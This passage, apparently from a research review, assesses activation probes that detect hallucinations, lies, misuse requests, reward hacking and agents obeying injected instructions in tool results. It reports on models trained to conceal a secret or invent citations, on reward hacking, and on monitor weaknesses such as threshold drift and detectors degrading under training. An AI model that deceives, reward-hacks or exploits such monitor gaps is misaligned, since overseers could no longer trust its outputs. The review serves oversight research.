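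Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already near chance. They seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from training.

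Some of the loss also comes from threshold drift. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, but at its chosen threshold it did little better than chance. Threshold errors can also distort published results. Earlier work reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73%.

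One of the study's trained models invents academic citations when asked about AI safety, and reasons about doing so. These citations look the same to a reader as honest hallucinations. A probe might catch them if it has learned to recognise invented names, but it might miss them if it has learned to recognise missing knowledge. The study doesn't show which would happen, because its detectors were tested on what the model said about its habit, not on the citations. Until someone tests detectors on such citations, a low hallucination score is no evidence that a model is honest.

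Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might be useful alongside other auditing tools.

### Probes that follow a role

Giving a model a role to play can also change a probe's readings. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes also scored these beliefs as more true than they did without the role.

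If the direction the probe reads controls the answer, removing it should bring the modern answers back. The standard way to remove a direction v, scaled to length 1, is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. Even with a 13% reduction, a model that had gone from calling 5% of the falsehoods true to calling 65% true would still call about 57% true. A probe placed where the model gives its answer matched the answers closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism.

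An earlier study seems to conflict with this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. They report that this changed what the models said but hardly changed how they represented truth. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama to play a role raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, while fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious raised the score of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28.

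The two studies' findings may be closer than their titles suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that, under role-play prompts, the truth scores of false claims fell less when the character would have accepted the claim than when the character would have rejected it. This held for all 15 characters. A probe's scores can therefore shift with the role even if false statements never score as high as true ones.

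Many commercial chatbots are given a role, such as tax adviser or tutor. If a role leads the model to make more false statements and also raises its truth scores, a detector will give fewer warnings even though there are more errors to catch. Neither study tested a hallucination probe, so this risk is unconfirmed. A simple check is to test the detector with the product's actual system prompt.

Ghosh's second result is further evidence that a direction can predict an answer without controlling it, so steering along that direction may not change the answer. The result also weakens the claim that a probe provides an independent check on the model, because the probe may partly be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

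### The case for using them anyway

The strongest argument for probes is their low cost, and the best evidence for it comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

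The probes also worked well as a first filter. The system accepts the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. Passing about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every request.

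A similar design would help with the million answers above. Suppose a slower check, such as a web search, confirms 90% of the detector's true alarms and 10% of its false ones. It would examine only the 135,000 flagged answers instead of all million, and would leave 36,000 true alarms and 9,500 false ones. Precision would rise from 30% to 79%, while the share of hallucinations caught would fall from 80% to 72%. The gain will be smaller if the detector and the slower check tend to make the same mistakes.

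Kramár and colleagues also found that a linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, because the harmless text diluted the signal. One false citation in a long report poses much the same problem. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe they chose averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

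Activations can also reveal problems that don't show in the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. The probes caught cases that another language model had missed when it read the agent's written reasoning. Reward hacking is a different failure from hallucination, and it was far more common in these tests, occurring in 50% to 96% of runs. False alarms hardly matter at such rates. But probes should have the same advantage in detecting confident errors, which give the reader no hint that anything is wrong.

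A probe's warning can also come early enough to act on, for example by stopping a payment that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is about to make.

### Invented values in tool calls

An agent asked to "book a flight to Sydney" may fill in a date that the user never gave. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, count any such value as a hallucination, even if it is what the user wanted. This definition is narrower than "a false statement of fact", and it has the advantage that readers can check the conversation to see whether the user supplied the value.

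The Latent Critic detector is a LoRA adapter that processes each tool call while the unmodified model generates it. When the call is complete, the system adds a special token and the adapter outputs a verdict, such as "ungrounded: date". The system can then block the call before it runs. The check adds less than 10 milliseconds per call.

To create training labels, the researchers had a large model play a user who reveals the details of a task bit by bit. A hidden list recorded which details the user had given so far, and any value the agent supplied too early counted as invented. These are the AUROC values for the two models they tested:

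| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, new benchmark | Llama-xLAM-2-8B | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Separate model that reads the text | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

The simple probe, the kind of detector most of this literature studies, fails on new tasks with both models. The Latent Critic transfers well with Qwen but not with Llama. On Llama, it is also barely better than a model that only reads the text, so how much it helps to read activations depends on the model. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh point out that the detector can work only if the agent's activations encode that a value is missing.

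At a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen, the Latent Critic detected 39% of the invented values, compared with 28% for the text reader and 4% for the linear probe. In the test data, 35% of the calls contained an invented value, so about 95% of the Latent Critic's warnings would be correct. If only 2% of calls contained one, 44% of its warnings would be correct.

The detector's signal appears late. Before the call, the average predicted probability that the model would invent a value was 20%. It rose to 95% once the model had written the name of the parameter whose value it was about to invent. The detector can therefore stop a bad call, but it can't predict one early enough to change the plan.

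The researchers also compared two ways of responding to a warning. In both, the system blocked the call. In one, it told the agent only that it had hallucinated, while in the other it named the invented parameter:

| | No detector | Blocked, general message | Blocked, parameter named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed values that were right | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
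| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Correct calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |

A general warning made the agent safer but less useful, because the agent often responded by guessing another value. Naming the parameter restored most of the lost usefulness, and the agent recovered from 37% of the blocked calls instead of 24%. This gives some support to the idea that a more specific diagnosis leads to a better remedy, although the detail that helped was the error's location, not its cause. The best agent still failed at nearly four tasks in five.

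Gao's results for agents are more discouraging. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, read tool results that contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and a probe predicted whether it would obey them. Gao ran each case ten times. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, had actual rates of 19% and 20%. Gao treats the test as too small because it fell short of the 40 cases of obedience required in advance. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, and still detected only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect at the 5% threshold.

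### From small open models to the leading ones

The hallucination experiments described so far mostly used open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, many from 2023 and 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are closed, far more capable, and often work as agents on long tasks. Capital One's support system, which runs on Llama-3.1-8B, comes closest to a field test for hallucinations.

Most of the evidence from stronger models concerns related problems. Goodfire's probes worked on Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, and Google's worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lie-detector study suggests that signals in activations may become easier to read as models improve, though only for prompted lies. Even on those, the best single-layer probe or probability-based detector on GLM 5.1, a strong open model, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

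Other changes make the detectors less reliable. Better models make fewer factual errors, which lowers a detector's precision even if it is just as good at spotting them. Longer tasks give it more chances to raise a false alarm. Developers update their models often, and each update can change which threshold works best. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector.

Only the developers of the leading models can read those models' activations, so only they can measure the net effect. The most useful figures they could publish are a detector's precision and recall at a fixed threshold, measured on ordinary traffic before and after a model update.
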